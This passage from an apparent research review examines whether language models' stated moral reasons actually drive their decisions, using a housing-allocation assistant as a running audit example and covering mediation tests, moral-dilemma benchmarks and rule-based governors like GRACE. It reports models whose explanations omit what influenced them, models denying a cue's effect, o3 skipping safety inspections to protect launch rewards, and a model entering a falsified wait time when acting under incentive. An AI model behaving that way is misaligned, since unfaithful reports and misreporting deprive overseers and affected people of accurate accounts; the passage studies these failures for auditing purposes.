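Now suppose that forms from A with B's reasoning had an approval rate of 58% instead of 55%. Switching from A's reasoning to B's would then lower the approval rate by two points on A's forms and still by five on B's. The direct effect would be 15 points with A's reasoning and 18 with B's, so between 15 and 18 of the 20 points would bypass the reasons. *Sharp bounds for posterior causal attribution given complete factual records* (2026) distinguishes a "pure" indirect effect from a "total" one. The pure effect, two points here, is the effect of changing the reasoning while the other factor stays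 at its old value, and the total effect, five points, is the effect when that factor is at its new value.

The interaction would itself be a finding, because it would mean that the same stated reason counts more heavily against families in B than against families in A in the assistant's decisions. The auditor has to run all four combinations to detect it. If she ran only three and calculated the indirect effect by subtraction, her figures would always add up, so their agreement would prove nothing. For this reason, *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* withdrew a check used in an earlier version.

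She also needs many runs. With 100 independent runs in each cell, the five-point indirect effect would have a standard error of about seven points, so she couldn't distinguish it from zero. About 5,000 runs per cell would reduce the standard error to one point. The postcode may also have decided the answer for some families and changed nothing for others, which the average wouldn't show.

### Evidence that influence can travel through the text

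Zaman and Srivastava made this calculation for planted hints. They first added the hint to the question but kept the original reasoning. Then they restored the original question and substituted the reasoning the model had written with the hint. To make the test demanding, they used only reasoning that never mentioned the hint. In all three small models they tested, a hint giving a professor's opinion had a measurable indirect effect on every task, so the hint had shaped the reasoning, which had then influenced the answer.

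When a data tag gave away the answer, most of the hint's influence was generally direct, but more of it came through the written reasoning when the hint was a black square. In one larger model, Qwen-3-32B, the reasoning written with the data tag made the hinted answer less likely, so the indirect effect was negative. A phrase such as "15 of the 20 points" makes sense only when the direct and indirect effects have the same sign.

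Macar and colleagues traced a hint's influence through a model's chain of thought sentence by sentence. For each of 40 questions on which a wrong hint had swayed a model, they chose one chain of thought that didn't mention the hint. They pasted its first sentence into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue from there 100 times, then did the same with the first two sentences, and so on. The hinted answer usually became gradually more common as they pasted more of the text, and no single sentence accounted for the increase. The hint seemed to influence many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider. The models wrote "Wait" 30% less often when the prompt contained a hint.

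They found something similar in a case close to the housing assistant. They asked Qwen3-8B whether to interview candidates for an IT job, using the same résumé under names that suggested a Black or White woman or man. Remarks that a candidate was overqualified strongly favoured rejection, and the name affected how often the model made different kinds of remark. These shifts helped explain the bias in its decisions. Every sentence in such a text might be true of the candidate and affect the outcome, even though the name influences which sentences appear. An auditor could detect this by counting how often each remark appears under each name, but not by checking the remarks one at a time.

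### Reasoning pasted into the wrong form

Every mixed case pairs a form with reasoning the model didn't write for it. Reasoning written for postcode B may mention a bus route or a school there, which contradicts a form from postcode A. Barez and colleagues warn that a model may behave unpredictably when it meets such a text. Its answer may then change because the input is strange rather than because the reasoning mattered.

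The resulting error could go in either direction in the housing figures. If the assistant ignores pasted text that doesn't suit the form, the mixed versions will get nearly the same approval rates as the unmixed forms, 60% for A and 40% for B. The auditor would conclude that almost all 20 points bypass the reasoning. If the assistant instead follows the pasted text, as the small models did with misleading reasoning about anachronisms, the mixed versions' approval rates will depend on that text, and she would conclude that almost none of the 20 points bypass the reasoning.

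She can reduce the problem by removing local details from the reasoning before she pastes it, and by leaving out texts the assistant would hardly ever write for the other postcode. If she has the model's weights, she can calculate how likely each text would be. If the estimate moves only from 15 points to 14 or 16, it is fairly secure. If it falls to 6, the original estimate mostly reflected how the assistant reacts to odd input rather than how it decides.

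## Test results on moral decisions

Most of the tests so far used quiz questions, sums or puzzles with known right answers. The housing assistant's notes cite moral reasons. Reasonable people can disagree about how much a second child should weigh against an earlier leaving date, so a bad ranking is harder to recognise and easier to defend with a respectable reason.

Some researchers compare a model's moral reasons with its choices, which can reveal an inconsistency but not its cause. Others change the case, the model's written reasoning or its opportunity to deliberate.

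### Reasons before and after a choice

In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) gave a wide range of language models 640 trolley problems, in which a self-driving car with failed brakes can spare only one of two groups. The groups had one to five people and varied in age, gender, social status and fitness. In one version, the models reasoned step by step before choosing, and in the other they explained their choice afterward.

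Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the reasons into 16 types. Eight were consequentialist, meaning they were based on a choice's results, such as the number of lives saved. The other eight were deontological, meaning they were based on duties, rights or fairness.

| Average across models | Reasons first | Decision first |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist share of the reasons | 52.6% | 61.5% |
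| Score for saving the larger group (1 = always) | 0.792 | 0.641 |

Reasoning written before the decision contained, on average, slightly more consequentialist reasons than duty-based ones. Samway and colleagues say that this reasoning favours duties, but that is true only in comparison with the explanations given afterwards. Reasoning first also does not always move a model towards duties. Five of six reasoning models gave a larger share of consequentialist reasons than the most similar ordinary model.

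The shift doesn't prove that the explanations given after the decision were rationalisations. Models that decided first saved the larger group less often, so they had different choices to explain. A model that saves one doctor instead of five criminals can't cite the number of lives saved, but it can cite the doctor's future contribution, which also counts as consequentialist. Comparing explanations only where the model made the same choice in both orders would remove this difference. Even then, a change in the reasons wouldn't show which set was faithful, if either was.

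Samway's team controlled whether the models wrote their reasons before or after choosing, so writing reasons first probably caused the models to save the larger group more often. But the experiment doesn't show which reasons made the difference, and neither do Ng and colleagues' experiments on people.

Samway's team also found that the reasons a model gave before deciding were a better predictor of how often it saved the larger group than the reasons it gave afterwards. They take this as a sign that the earlier reasons are more faithful, but they concede that they can't establish causality. The correlation is across whole models, so it can't show that a reason mattered in any particular case.

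Sorting moral texts by theory also has limits. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, had models reason about moral questions in four steps, then used another model to divide 100 points among five ethical theories at each step. The leading theory changed in 55% to 58% of the moves from one step to the next, but it most often had only about 35 points, so a small shift in points could change which theory led. Mixing theories may also help. When Huang and colleagues told six OpenAI models to keep to one theory, the models' agreement with the benchmarks' answers fell from 60.8% to 53.4%. If the housing assistant's note cites need in one sentence and equal treatment in the next, that is not enough to show that the assistant is insincere.

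### High principles and ordinary choices

The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg ranked moral reasoning in six stages, from avoiding punishment, through meeting social expectations and following rules, to abstract principles such as universal rights. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) applied this scale to more than 600 answers that 13 models gave to six dilemmas, including one about stealing food and one about breaking a promise. A model acting as judge assigned each answer to a stage, and the team compared three such judges.

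The judges put 86% of the models' answers in the top two stages, where Kasat's team place only about 20% of people. About half of people reason mainly at the fourth stage, which covers law and social order, but only 10% of the answers were at that stage. The choice of dilemma and the style of the prompt made little difference.

Some models also gave reasons from the top two stages for actions that seemed to belong to the third or fourth. Kasat and colleagues call this moral decoupling and found it most often in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B. Across all the models, reasons and actions were still clearly associated (0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1).

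These results show at most an inconsistency between reasons and actions, because nobody edited the reasons to see whether the actions changed. Even the inconsistency is open to doubt, because Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, and reasons at different stages can lead to the same action. In his best-known dilemma, which Kasat's team included, Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug for his dying wife because he can't afford it. Someone might tell him not to steal it because he would go to prison, or because another patient has an equal right to it, so it is unclear what a fourth-stage action would be. A model judge may also wrongly rate polished language as advanced reasoning.

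The 86% figure still matters to an auditor because, if nearly every answer appeals to dignity or rights, she can't use those appeals to tell a faithful explanation from a rationalisation.

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) reports better agreement between models' principles and their choices. It gave six models 1,296 prompts about someone who witnesses a crime committed by anyone from a stranger to a close relative. The models had to judge whether reporting the crime is right, predict whether people would report it, or decide whether to report it themselves. They usually judged that reporting was right, but predicted that people would report friends and relatives less often. Their own decisions were closer to their moral judgments than to their predictions about people.

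This result shows that the judgement and the decision were consistent, but it doesn't show that the judgement produced the decision. Training that rewards approved answers could have produced both. The models also only had to state an intention, and they had no incentive to do anything else.

### Reasons that leave out an influence or exaggerate it

In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, Tafveez (2026) had GPT-5.5, o3, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 decide whether to launch a new system, for example in healthcare or fraud detection. The model could inspect safety evidence first or launch at once. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failed one lost 150, and cancelling earned nothing. The prompt gave the likelihood and severity of a problem and the penalty for inspecting, and the model had to explain its decision in a few sentences.

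Tafveez then took cases in which a model had skipped the inspection and changed one feature at a time.

| Change to the case | Decisions that switched to inspection | Explanations that mentioned the change |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection made free | 91–100% | 97–100% |
| Severity raised | 79–100% | 84–100% |
| Likelihood of a problem raised to 70% | 9–66%; Sonnet 4.6: 30% | Sonnet 4.6: 92–97% |
| Evidence described as a report to find instead of scattered records | 48–80% | 20–68% |

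The last row is evidence of a causal gap, because changing the description of the evidence changed many decisions and the explanations often didn't mention it. Tafveez had chosen 25 cases per model in which this change was likely to matter, so the figures show that it can change a decision, but not how often it does in general. The edit also required rewording the likelihood and severity, which may account for some of the effect.

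Sonnet 4.6 had the opposite problem with likelihood. It nearly always mentioned likelihood, but likelihood seldom changed its decision. This alone doesn't make the explanations false, because someone can take a higher risk into account and still think the inspection is too expensive.

Most of the explanations weighed expected gains and losses. If every missed problem caused a failed launch, finding one would save 150 points, so an inspection would be worth 15 points on average when the likelihood of a problem was 10%, and 105 when it was 70%. The highest fixed deduction for an inspection was 60 points, so a model that weighed expected gains and losses would always inspect at 70%. A minor problem might not cause a failure, so some of the decisions to skip could still be sound. Sonnet 4.6 probably gave likelihood some weight, but less than its explanations suggested. Over the whole benchmark,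 it inspected in 60% of cases when the likelihood was 10% and in 81% when it was 70%.

Tafveez also looked for wilful ignorance, since people sometimes avoid information that they would have to act on. In some cases, the prompt required the launch team to fix whatever the inspection found. No explanation for skipping the inspection gave this requirement as the reason. Yet when Tafveez removed the requirement, o3 switched to inspecting in 64% of the selected cases, while GPT-5.5 switched in none of 23 cases.

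In a separate experiment with free inspections, o3 always inspected when there was no duty, but did so only 40% of the time when the duty came with a threat of delay or cancellation. Without the threat of cancellation, the rate was 86%. This suggests that o3 was mostly trying to avoid losing the points for a launch.

### Asking a model what influenced it

An auditor might ask the assistant whether something swayed it. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues, 2026) tested this on five model families (DeepSeek, Grok, GPT-5.2, Llama and Qwen). The models chose which group of people to save, answered questions about social stereotypes, and resolved everyday dilemmas. The researchers added a short cue favouring one option, such as a user saying they would prefer to save the young, and then a matching cue for the other.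 On average, the cues moved choices by 12 to 18 percentage points.

Some cues backfired. For example, a remark in favour of the young could lead a model to save the old more often. Backfires made up 17.7% of the statistically significant effects on whom to save. The researchers then asked the models whether the prompt contained an attempt to influence them and, if so, whether it had affected their choice. In 78% of the trials from significant backfires, the model correctly identified the cue but denied that it had made a difference. The exception was DeepSeek, which had few backfires but admitted in 92% of those trials that the cue had affected its choice.

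The cue caused the shift, because the researchers changed nothing else, but this doesn't mean that 78% of the answers were false. Suppose a cue in favour of the young raises the number of trials in which a model saves the old from 50 in 100 to 65. At least 15 choices must have changed, but the model might have made the other 50 anyway. If it denies any influence in all 65 trials, 50 of the denials could be true. Nobody can tell which ones, so an auditor learns more from comparing the rates with and without the cue than from asking the model about a single decision.

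She should also test cues in both directions. On questions about whom to save and about stereotypes, one cue had a significantly stronger effect than its opposite in about four in ten of the conditions where a model at first showed no preference between two groups. For example, a housing assistant might treat two districts equally on plain forms but respond more to a caseworker's plea for a family from one of them.

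When models reasoned before answering the questions about whom to save, the effect of personal preferences, emotional appeals and role-play on their choices fell by 65% on average, but the effect of worked examples more than tripled. Some models treated the examples as evidence of a hidden rule and looked for a justification that fitted it. If the council gives its assistant old decisions as a guide, deliberation could increase the influence of the bias in those decisions.

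### A protection rule in the reasoning

In *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a moral rule that models often state. In one scene, a Labrador is standing in five centimetres of clean water when an e-book reader falls in. The model must say which it would deal with first, and why. Across the scenes, nine models put the person or animal first in 7% to 79% of their answers, even though it was in little danger. Four human raters never did, but the researchers had chosen the scenes partly by asking reviewers whether they would save the object first.

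The researchers compared two sizes of Qwen3.5 before and after post-training, the stage when developers turn a program that continues text into an assistant.

| | Smaller model, before | Smaller model, after | Larger model, before | Larger model, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put the person or animal first | 28.3% | 31.6% | 33.3% | 37.0% |
| Justified that choice by a general rule | 32.6% | 79.1% | 51.7% | 86.4% |

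The small increases in the first row could be due to chance, but the explanations changed much more. Before post-training, the models often justified the choice by adding a danger that wasn't in the scene. Afterwards, they usually cited a rule such as "living beings come before property". The models could evidently make the same choice without stating the rule, which could suggest that post-training only gave them a better rationalisation.

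Li and colleagues found that editing the reasoning models write before they choose can change their choices. In four models, inserting a sentence that gave people or animals priority over property led the models to favour the living being 19 to 38 percentage points more often than inserting a neutral sentence did. A reminder that the object faced the greater damage shifted choices towards the object by at most 5 points. The large effect of the priority rule is unsurprising, since the rule almost specified the answer.

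Their second edit, which is more informative, replaced the rule with a neutral sentence wherever a model had written it unprompted. Three Qwen models then put the living being first 10 to 15 percentage points less often, while rewording the rule without changing its meaning caused no such drop. The fourth model's 9-point drop could have been due to chance. Stating the rule therefore affected the choices of at least three models. But after the edit, those three still put the living being first in 52% to 68% of cases, so many of their choices didn't depend on the rule.

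The two sets of results are consistent. Li's team compared the models before and after post-training with deliberation switched off, so those explanations mostly accompanied an answer that the model hadn't reasoned about first. The edits, however, changed reasoning that came before the answer. The same rule may therefore have no effect on the answer when it appears in an accompanying explanation, but help to determine the answer when it appears in the reasoning beforehand.

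Two statements in the same text can also have different effects. Some models had correctly stated that the object faced the greater risk. Removing that conclusion made dots3-note-prev choose the object 15.6 points less often, but had no detectable effect on Qwen3.5-27B. If an auditor finds that the housing assistant's remark about dependants affects its decision, they still have to test its remark about urgency.

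### Acting against a stated judgement

*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tested whether models do what they judge to be right. In one of its 248 scenarios, Dana works in a hospital office and enters the average emergency wait, which was 38 minutes. If the figure were below 30, the hospital would receive a bonus that pays for three jobs, including hers. As an observer, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, consistently judged that Dana should enter the true figure. When it had to act as Dana, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 runs.

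Every scenario had a matching version without the incentive. This control was necessary because the model could reason before judging but had to act immediately, so its judgments and actions might differ even without an incentive. The experiment also included runs in which the operator ordered the model to break the norm, to check that the test could detect a large gap.

OLMo-3 acted against its own judgement in 19% of scenarios with the incentive, 10% without it and 58% under orders. These figures cover only scenarios in which it sometimes broke the norm, or nearly always did so despite judging it wrong, so they aren't rates for moral decisions in general. The difference of about 10 points between the first two figures is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0 to 19. The effect of the incentive was 5.4 points, with an interval from 2.1 to 8.6, on a finer measure based on the probability the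 model gave each option.

Over a wider set of 586 scenarios, chosen without using the model's own behaviour, the effect was 1.8 points for OLMo-3 and 2.8 for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Three other small models showed no detectable effect. One of them, Tulu 3, has the same underlying model as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but different post-training, so the gap depends partly on post-training. Because the twin scenarios differ only in the incentive, these results are evidence that the incentive causes a gap between judgement and action in two of the five models.

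Reblitz-Richardson then had those two models think about what was at stake before acting. Writing anything might change a model's choice, so in a control condition the models restated the situation in detail without evaluating it. Both tasks had a limit of 512 tokens (words or word fragments).

| | OLMo-3 | Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the reasoning finished within the limit | 8% | 90% |
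| Change in the probability of breaking the norm, compared with restating | −7.7 points | −35.0 points |
| The same, compared with a restatement cut short | −11.2 points | −32.0 points |

Moral deliberation moved both models towards their own judgement, and the length of the text can't explain the effect. However, OLMo-3 rarely finished reasoning within the token limit, so the test forced an answer from an incomplete argument. The shortened restatement rules out the interruption itself as the cause, but it doesn't show what the model would have done if it had finished. With 2,048 tokens, its choice stayed the same in 12 of 16 scenarios and changed in the other four, not always in the same direction. The limit also makes it impossible to say that deliberation works better on Llama-3.1 than on OLMo-3.

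Part of the effect may come from a reminder of the norm at stake. A single sentence naming the norm, with no reasoning, produced about a third of OLMo-3's improvement, though the true share could be anywhere from 18% to 64%. Deliberation also reduced violations in the twins without an incentive, so its effect wasn't limited to countering the incentive.

In nearly all these scenarios, following the norm was also the less harmful choice. Reblitz-Richardson therefore had Claude and GPT models write a second set, in which following a written approval rule would let an absent person suffer a loss. Breaking the rule openly would prevent the loss and would not benefit the model. The test used the 264 scenarios in which two AI raters agreed that following the rule was the more harmful choice.

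Reasoning before answering made all three models tested less likely to prevent the loss. GPT-OSS-20B broke the rule to protect the person in 54% of scenarios when it answered at once, but in only 25% after reasoning. OLMo-3 also followed the rule more often after reasoning. Llama-3.1 changed much less, and mostly switched to contacting someone who could approve an exception, which would be too late. Reblitz-Richardson reviewed ten of these scenarios and chose to break the rule in nine.

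Closer agreement between an assistant's stated principle and its action is an improvement only if the principle suits the case. Suppose the council requires a landlord's letter by Friday, and a family who will be on the street that night can't get theirs until Monday. An assistant that deliberates may be more likely to refuse them, and the reasons it gives may be entirely faithful.

### Right answers and right grounds

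An auditor needs the distinction that *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) draws between moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, and moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Suppose the housing assistant favours certain districts, and this year's most urgent applicants happen to live there. Its ranking may be perfect this year, but if a factory closes in another district next year, it will rank the newly homeless families there too low. An assistant that responds to urgency would adjust its ranking. This is why Haas's team consider competence important for predicting how a model will behave. UAB, one co-author's university, gives allocating organ transplants as an example of a decision that calls for evidence of competence.

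Common tests of moral ability provide little of this evidence. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue in *Beyond Verdicts* that existing evaluations may not assess the moral reasoning that real decisions need, because they mostly check whether a model's verdicts match people's. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, also criticise tests that point out the morally important facts in advance. Giving the housing assistant the leaving date in a labelled box has this problem. The auditor could test whether the assistant recognises urgency for itself by putting the date in the middle of a long letter about the family's furniture and the children's school.

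Huang and colleagues describe a benchmark called MoReBench, which scores a model's reasoning against 23,018 criteria written by experts. Unlike a check of verdicts, these scores can show whether the written reasoning covers the right considerations. That reasoning could still meet every criterion without affecting the decision.

Haas and colleagues call for both adversarial and confirmatory evaluations. The auditor of the housing assistant could try to make irrelevant facts change the ranking, and also confirm that relevant facts do change it. She needs both tests, because an assistant that ignored everything on the form would pass the first.

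Which facts are relevant to a moral decision can depend on who is deciding. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, took moral dilemmas and added details that might justify breaking a rule. One detail spelled out the benefits, another described the suffering vividly, and a third turned a stranger into a relative. Most of the 22 models became more willing to break the rule, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points. People in a small survey shifted too, most of all when the stranger became a relative. Kinship may be a good reason for a parent to smuggle medicine for her child, but it doesn't justify a council's assistant favouring an official's cousin.

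The auditor can then treat each moral reason in a note as a claim to test. If the assistant refused the mother because other families' needs were more urgent, an earlier leaving date should improve her position, but a caseworker's plea should help only if it adds a relevant fact. The same date should count equally for a family in another district.

These tests can't determine how much weight urgency should have relative to a second child. Haas's team lists moral pluralism, the existence of more than one reasonable moral view, among the difficulties of judging competence. The council has to choose that balance and defend it publicly. The auditor can then check whether the assistant applies it, including when the budget is tight and the prompt mentions a savings target.

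## Building decisions from explicit moral reasons

The housing assistant's design doesn't force its ranking to depend on the reasons it gives, which is why an auditor needs so many tests. Some researchers have tried to build in that dependence by having one component work out which actions are permissible, using rules that people can read. The rest of the system can choose only among those actions.

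Researchers in machine ethics, the field that tries to build moral limits into machines, had similar ideas long before chatbots. As Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues recount in *Mechanical Conscience* (2026), Ronald Arkin designed an "ethical governor" that blocks or alters any use of force by an autonomous weapon that would violate the laws of war or the rules of engagement. Alan Winfield's team proposed a "consequence engine" that simulates a robot's possible actions and filters out those with unacceptable outcomes. Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson addressed where the rules should come from by having a program infer principles of medical ethics from cases that ethicists had already judged.

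### Default rules and priorities

Several newer designs take their logic from the philosopher John Horty's book *Reasons as Defaults* (2012). *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) describes the three parts of this logic: a set of facts *W*, a set of default rules *D*, and a priority order, written <. A default rule links a fact to an action it favours, so the fact serves as a normative reason. The rule holds unless a stronger one opposes it.

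Take the family who will be on the street tonight but can't get a landlord's letter until Monday. Suppose the council has two rules:

- δ₁: if the letter is missing, withhold the room.
- δ₂: if the family has nowhere to sleep tonight, give them a room.

The facts are that the letter is missing, the family has nowhere to sleep, and the assistant can't both give and withhold a room. The council ranks the second rule higher, so δ₁ < δ₂.

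To reach a conclusion, the program looks for a set of rules *S* that it can consistently follow. A rule is *triggered* if its condition follows from the facts and the conclusions of the rules in *S*. It is *conflicted* if those facts and conclusions rule out what it recommends. It is *defeated* if a higher-ranking triggered rule recommends something incompatible with it. The binding rules are the ones that remain:

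$$\text{Binding}(S)=\{\delta\in D:\ \delta\text{ is triggered, not conflicted and not defeated}\}$$

Horty calls *S* a proper scenario if it contains exactly its own binding rules, that is, if *S* = Binding(*S*). With two rules there are four sets to try:

| Set *S* | Binding rules | Proper? |
|---|---|---|
| Neither rule | δ₂ | No |
| δ₁ only | None: δ₂ defeats δ₁, and δ₁'s conclusion rules out δ₂ | No |
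| δ₂ only | δ₂ | Yes |
| Both rules | None: their conclusions contradict each other | No |

Only one set is proper, so the assistant ought to give the family a room. The rule about letters still applies to families who have somewhere to sleep. If the council had not ranked the rules, δ₁ alone and δ₂ alone would each be a proper set, and it would follow only that the assistant ought to do one or the other.

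### An agent that learns from corrections

Baum and colleagues put this logic into a reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error to collect numerical rewards. Their agent has to carry a package across a narrow bridge. People wander about, and may fall into the water and drown. If the agent steps onto a part of the bridge where someone is standing, it knocks that person in. At each step, the agent does the following:

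1. It takes in the morally relevant facts, such as "someone is drowning".
2. It finds the duties that these facts trigger, and checks whether any single move is compatible with all of them.
3. It works out the proper scenarios. If there are several, it picks one at random.
4. It removes every move that is incompatible with the duties in that scenario.
5. It chooses among the remaining moves in the usual way, by expected reward.

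The agent starts with no rules and learns them from a moral judge, who may be a person or a program. If the agent waits at the bridge while someone drowns, the judge tells it that it should have attempted a rescue because someone was drowning. The agent adds this rule if it doesn't already have it, and ranks it above every rule it was following at the time. A single correction therefore settles how these rules rank in all later cases. If another judge gave the opposite correction, each rule would outrank the other. Baum and colleagues leave inconsistent feedback and any evaluation of the agent to later work.

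In her master's thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) built the agent and tested it, mostly on a seven-by-seven grid. The agent has separate neural networks for delivering the package, rescuing people and predicting which moves would push someone off the bridge, and the rules determine which network controls its behaviour. The judge was a program with fixed rules that ranked rescuing people above not pushing anyone off the bridge. After 100 practice runs with the judge's corrections, the agent had learned both rules and the ranking.

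For comparison, Dargasz trained another agent on a single reward that combined delivery with the two moral aims, using an existing method to set the weight of the moral part high enough that it always took precedence.

| Result in 1,000 test runs | Agent with rules | Agent with a combined reward |
|---|---|---|
| Packages delivered | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Runs in which somebody fell or was pushed in | 631 | 874 |
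| Rescues | 631 | 874 |
| People pushed off the bridge | 44 | 0 |

The agent with rules pushed people only in the 44 runs in which its duties conflicted. The other agent waited one step for the bridge to clear and still reached the swimmer in time. It had also learned where a person would fall in, and waited there. The agent with rules often finished its delivery before anyone fell, so it had fewer people to rescue.

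Dargasz regards both of the other agent's habits as overfitting, meaning it learned quirks of one simulated world that wouldn't hold elsewhere. This is convincing for waiting at the spot where someone always falls, but less so for pausing at the bridge, since a careful human rescuer who saw there was time would pause too. Her defence is that the judge doesn't know how long a swimmer can stay afloat or whether a collision will knock anyone in, and that putting the rescue first is reasonable without this knowledge.

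She then made both matters random and started every run with the two duties in conflict. With a 10% risk of drowning at each step, the agent completed the rescue in 761 of 1,000 runs and pushed people into the water 456 times. With a 30% risk, it completed only 413 rescues but still pushed people in 450 times. It gave the same faithful reason throughout. Dargasz concedes that such a change in the odds might justify a different ranking, and that the agent's rules can't yet take probabilities into account.

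Dargasz's experiments also give some evidence that the stated reasons constrain the agent. It waits when someone is on the bridge and nobody is in the water, but goes ahead when someone is also drowning. This comparison changes the facts but not the rules. A more direct test would be to train a second agent to rank not pushing above rescuing and see whether the 44 pushes disappeared. Dargasz wrote judges with different rankings but used the same one in all her experiments.

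### The parts of GRACE

GRACE, short for "Governor for Reason-Aligned Containment", extends the idea to AI agents of almost any kind, including language models. In *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026) argue that most agents use one opaque process both to pursue their goals and to respect moral limits, so nobody can inspect or correct the moral part separately. GRACE divides the work among three modules and adds an outside adviser.

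| Part | What it receives | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Moral module | The situation and any correction | The permitted types of action, and optionally the reasons for them |
| Decision module | The situation and the permitted types | One proposed action |
| Guard | The situation, the permitted types and the proposal | The action, if it fits a permitted type; otherwise a rejection, perhaps with an alternative |
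| Moral advisor | The situation and the agent's action | Nothing if the action was acceptable; otherwise a correction |

The moral module has to use explicit logic, and Jahn and colleagues adapt Horty's logic for this. The decision module contains the original agent, which may be a neural network that nobody can interpret.

Moral rules apply to types of action, such as "report the risk", while an agent carries out small operations, such as dialling a number. Jahn and colleagues cite Davidson's observation that a single movement can be moving a finger, pulling a trigger and committing murder. The guard has to check whether an operation belongs to a permitted type.

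If *o* is what the agent observes and Φ is the set of permitted types, then each decision takes three steps:

$$\Phi=\text{Moral}(o),\qquad a_{\text{proposed}}=\text{Decision}(\Phi,o),\qquad a=\text{Guard}(a_{\text{proposed}},\Phi,o)$$

The decision module receives *o* as well as Φ, so *o* can still influence the decision directly. In the housing case, the module could use the postcode to choose among the permitted options. Jahn and colleagues mention in a footnote that the moral module could hide sensitive details from the decision module, but they treat this as optional.

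A correction specifies the agent's action, the type of action the advisor expected, and the reason. The moral module then finds the source of the error. If the rules wrongly excluded the expected type of action, the moral module changes them. If the rules were right, the decision module chose badly and the guard failed to stop it, so the moral module passes the correction to both.

### A patient who asks for no intervention

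Jahn and colleagues illustrate GRACE with an invented therapy assistant called TherapAI. It starts with two rules: protect a patient's sensitive information, and follow the patient's explicit wishes. The second rule ranks higher.

A depressed patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. His location is sensitive, so the privacy rule applies. He has expressed no wish, and there is no rule about danger, so the only permitted type of action is protecting his location. Because an effective emergency call would disclose it, the decision module does nothing. The guard approves this choice because it reveals no information.

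The advisor objects that the assistant should have reported the risk because the harm was foreseeable. The moral module finds that reporting wasn't among the permitted types of action, so the rules were at fault. It adds a rule that foreseeable harm calls for a report and ranks it above privacy, the only rule that had applied.

The patient then sends the same message with a request not to intervene, and all three rules apply. The risk rule defeats the privacy rule. It also conflicts with the rule to respect the patient's wish, but the advisor has never ranked those two. The moral module therefore permits either reporting the danger or respecting the wish, and leaves the choice to the decision module.

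In the example, the decision module proposes a call, and the guard checks that the number belongs to an emergency service. The guard would also have approved staying silent. The stated reasons explain why both options were open, but not why the assistant chose to call. Jahn and colleagues suggest that the decision module might estimate how serious the danger is, or how likely an intervention is to succeed. It might also consider which option best serves its own goal. If the developers had rewarded it for keeping patients in therapy, it might stay silent because patients tend to leave after an emergency call. Any explanation it gave for that choice would need to be tested in the same way as a chain of thought.

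*Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) illustrates why this gap matters with an email agent that is negotiating a deal under a duty of confidentiality. The duty rules out disclosure instead of giving the agent something to weigh against closing the deal, so a stalled negotiation is no reason to disclose. The paper argues that today's alignment training can't instil this kind of exclusion, and that the remedy is to change the system's architecture. GRACE can provide the exclusion when its rules settle a case, because the rules remove options before the decision module compares the usefulness of those that remain. But when the rules leave a moral conflict open, the agent's own goal can help decide it.

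The advisor could close the gap by ranking the risk rule above patients' wishes. But the rule covers every foreseeable harm, so it would override a patient's request for silence even when the harm was minor, until someone added an exception.

Oddly, protecting the patient's location is also no longer on the list of permitted types, even though the assistant could keep it private while respecting his wish. Under Horty's definition, once the facts trigger the risk rule, it defeats the privacy rule, even if the assistant then doesn't report the risk. Read literally, the guard would let TherapAI honour the patient's wish while giving his location to someone who had no intention of helping him. Another rule could prevent this, but someone would have to notice the problem first.

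### When a valid derivation misleads

The moral reasons a GRACE agent gives are the steps it used to work out what it was allowed to do. Without the risk rule, TherapAI would go back to ignoring the first message. Because the explanation constrains the decision by construction, an auditor doesn't have to wonder whether the agent wrote it for show. She still has to check that the agent got the facts right, that its rules covered the case, and that its action matched the description in the rules.

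In Dargasz's experiments, the simulation supplied the morally relevant facts, and they were always correct. A real therapy assistant would have to extract them from what patients write. The patient in the example announces his plan, but if he had written only that he wouldn't need next week's appointment, some component would have had to judge whether harm was foreseeable. If it wrongly judged that it wasn't, the risk rule would not apply, even though the derivation contained no error.

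The housing assistant could go wrong in the same way. If a language model reads the forms and its urgency ratings are biased by postcode, applying the explicit rules correctly will still produce a biased ranking. The auditor would therefore have to test both the language model and the rules.

Gaps in the rules are harder to find in advance. TherapAI learned about danger only after it had failed a patient. Dargasz suggests starting an agent with a basic set of reasons that many ethical theories support, which would prevent the most obvious failures of this kind.

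Priorities also can't express everything people mean by weighing reasons. In Horty's logic, a single higher-ranking rule overrides any number of lower-ranking rules that conflict with it. If the council ranks leaving dates above all else, a family leaving on Monday will always come before one leaving on Tuesday, even if the second family has four children, a disabled parent and a court date. GRACE allows combined conditions, so the council could write a higher-ranking rule for that combination of facts, but ten factors can form 1,013 combinations of two or more.

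Batzorig and colleagues propose a filter that adds reasons up. It scores how badly an action violates each norm, multiplies each score by a weight, and corrects the action to reduce the total. It also keeps a running total across actions, because a series of individually acceptable actions can form an unacceptable pattern, which governors that check one action at a time may miss. The drawback is that a large enough benefit can outweigh a norm violation, so the email agent might disclose the secret if the deal were valuable enough.

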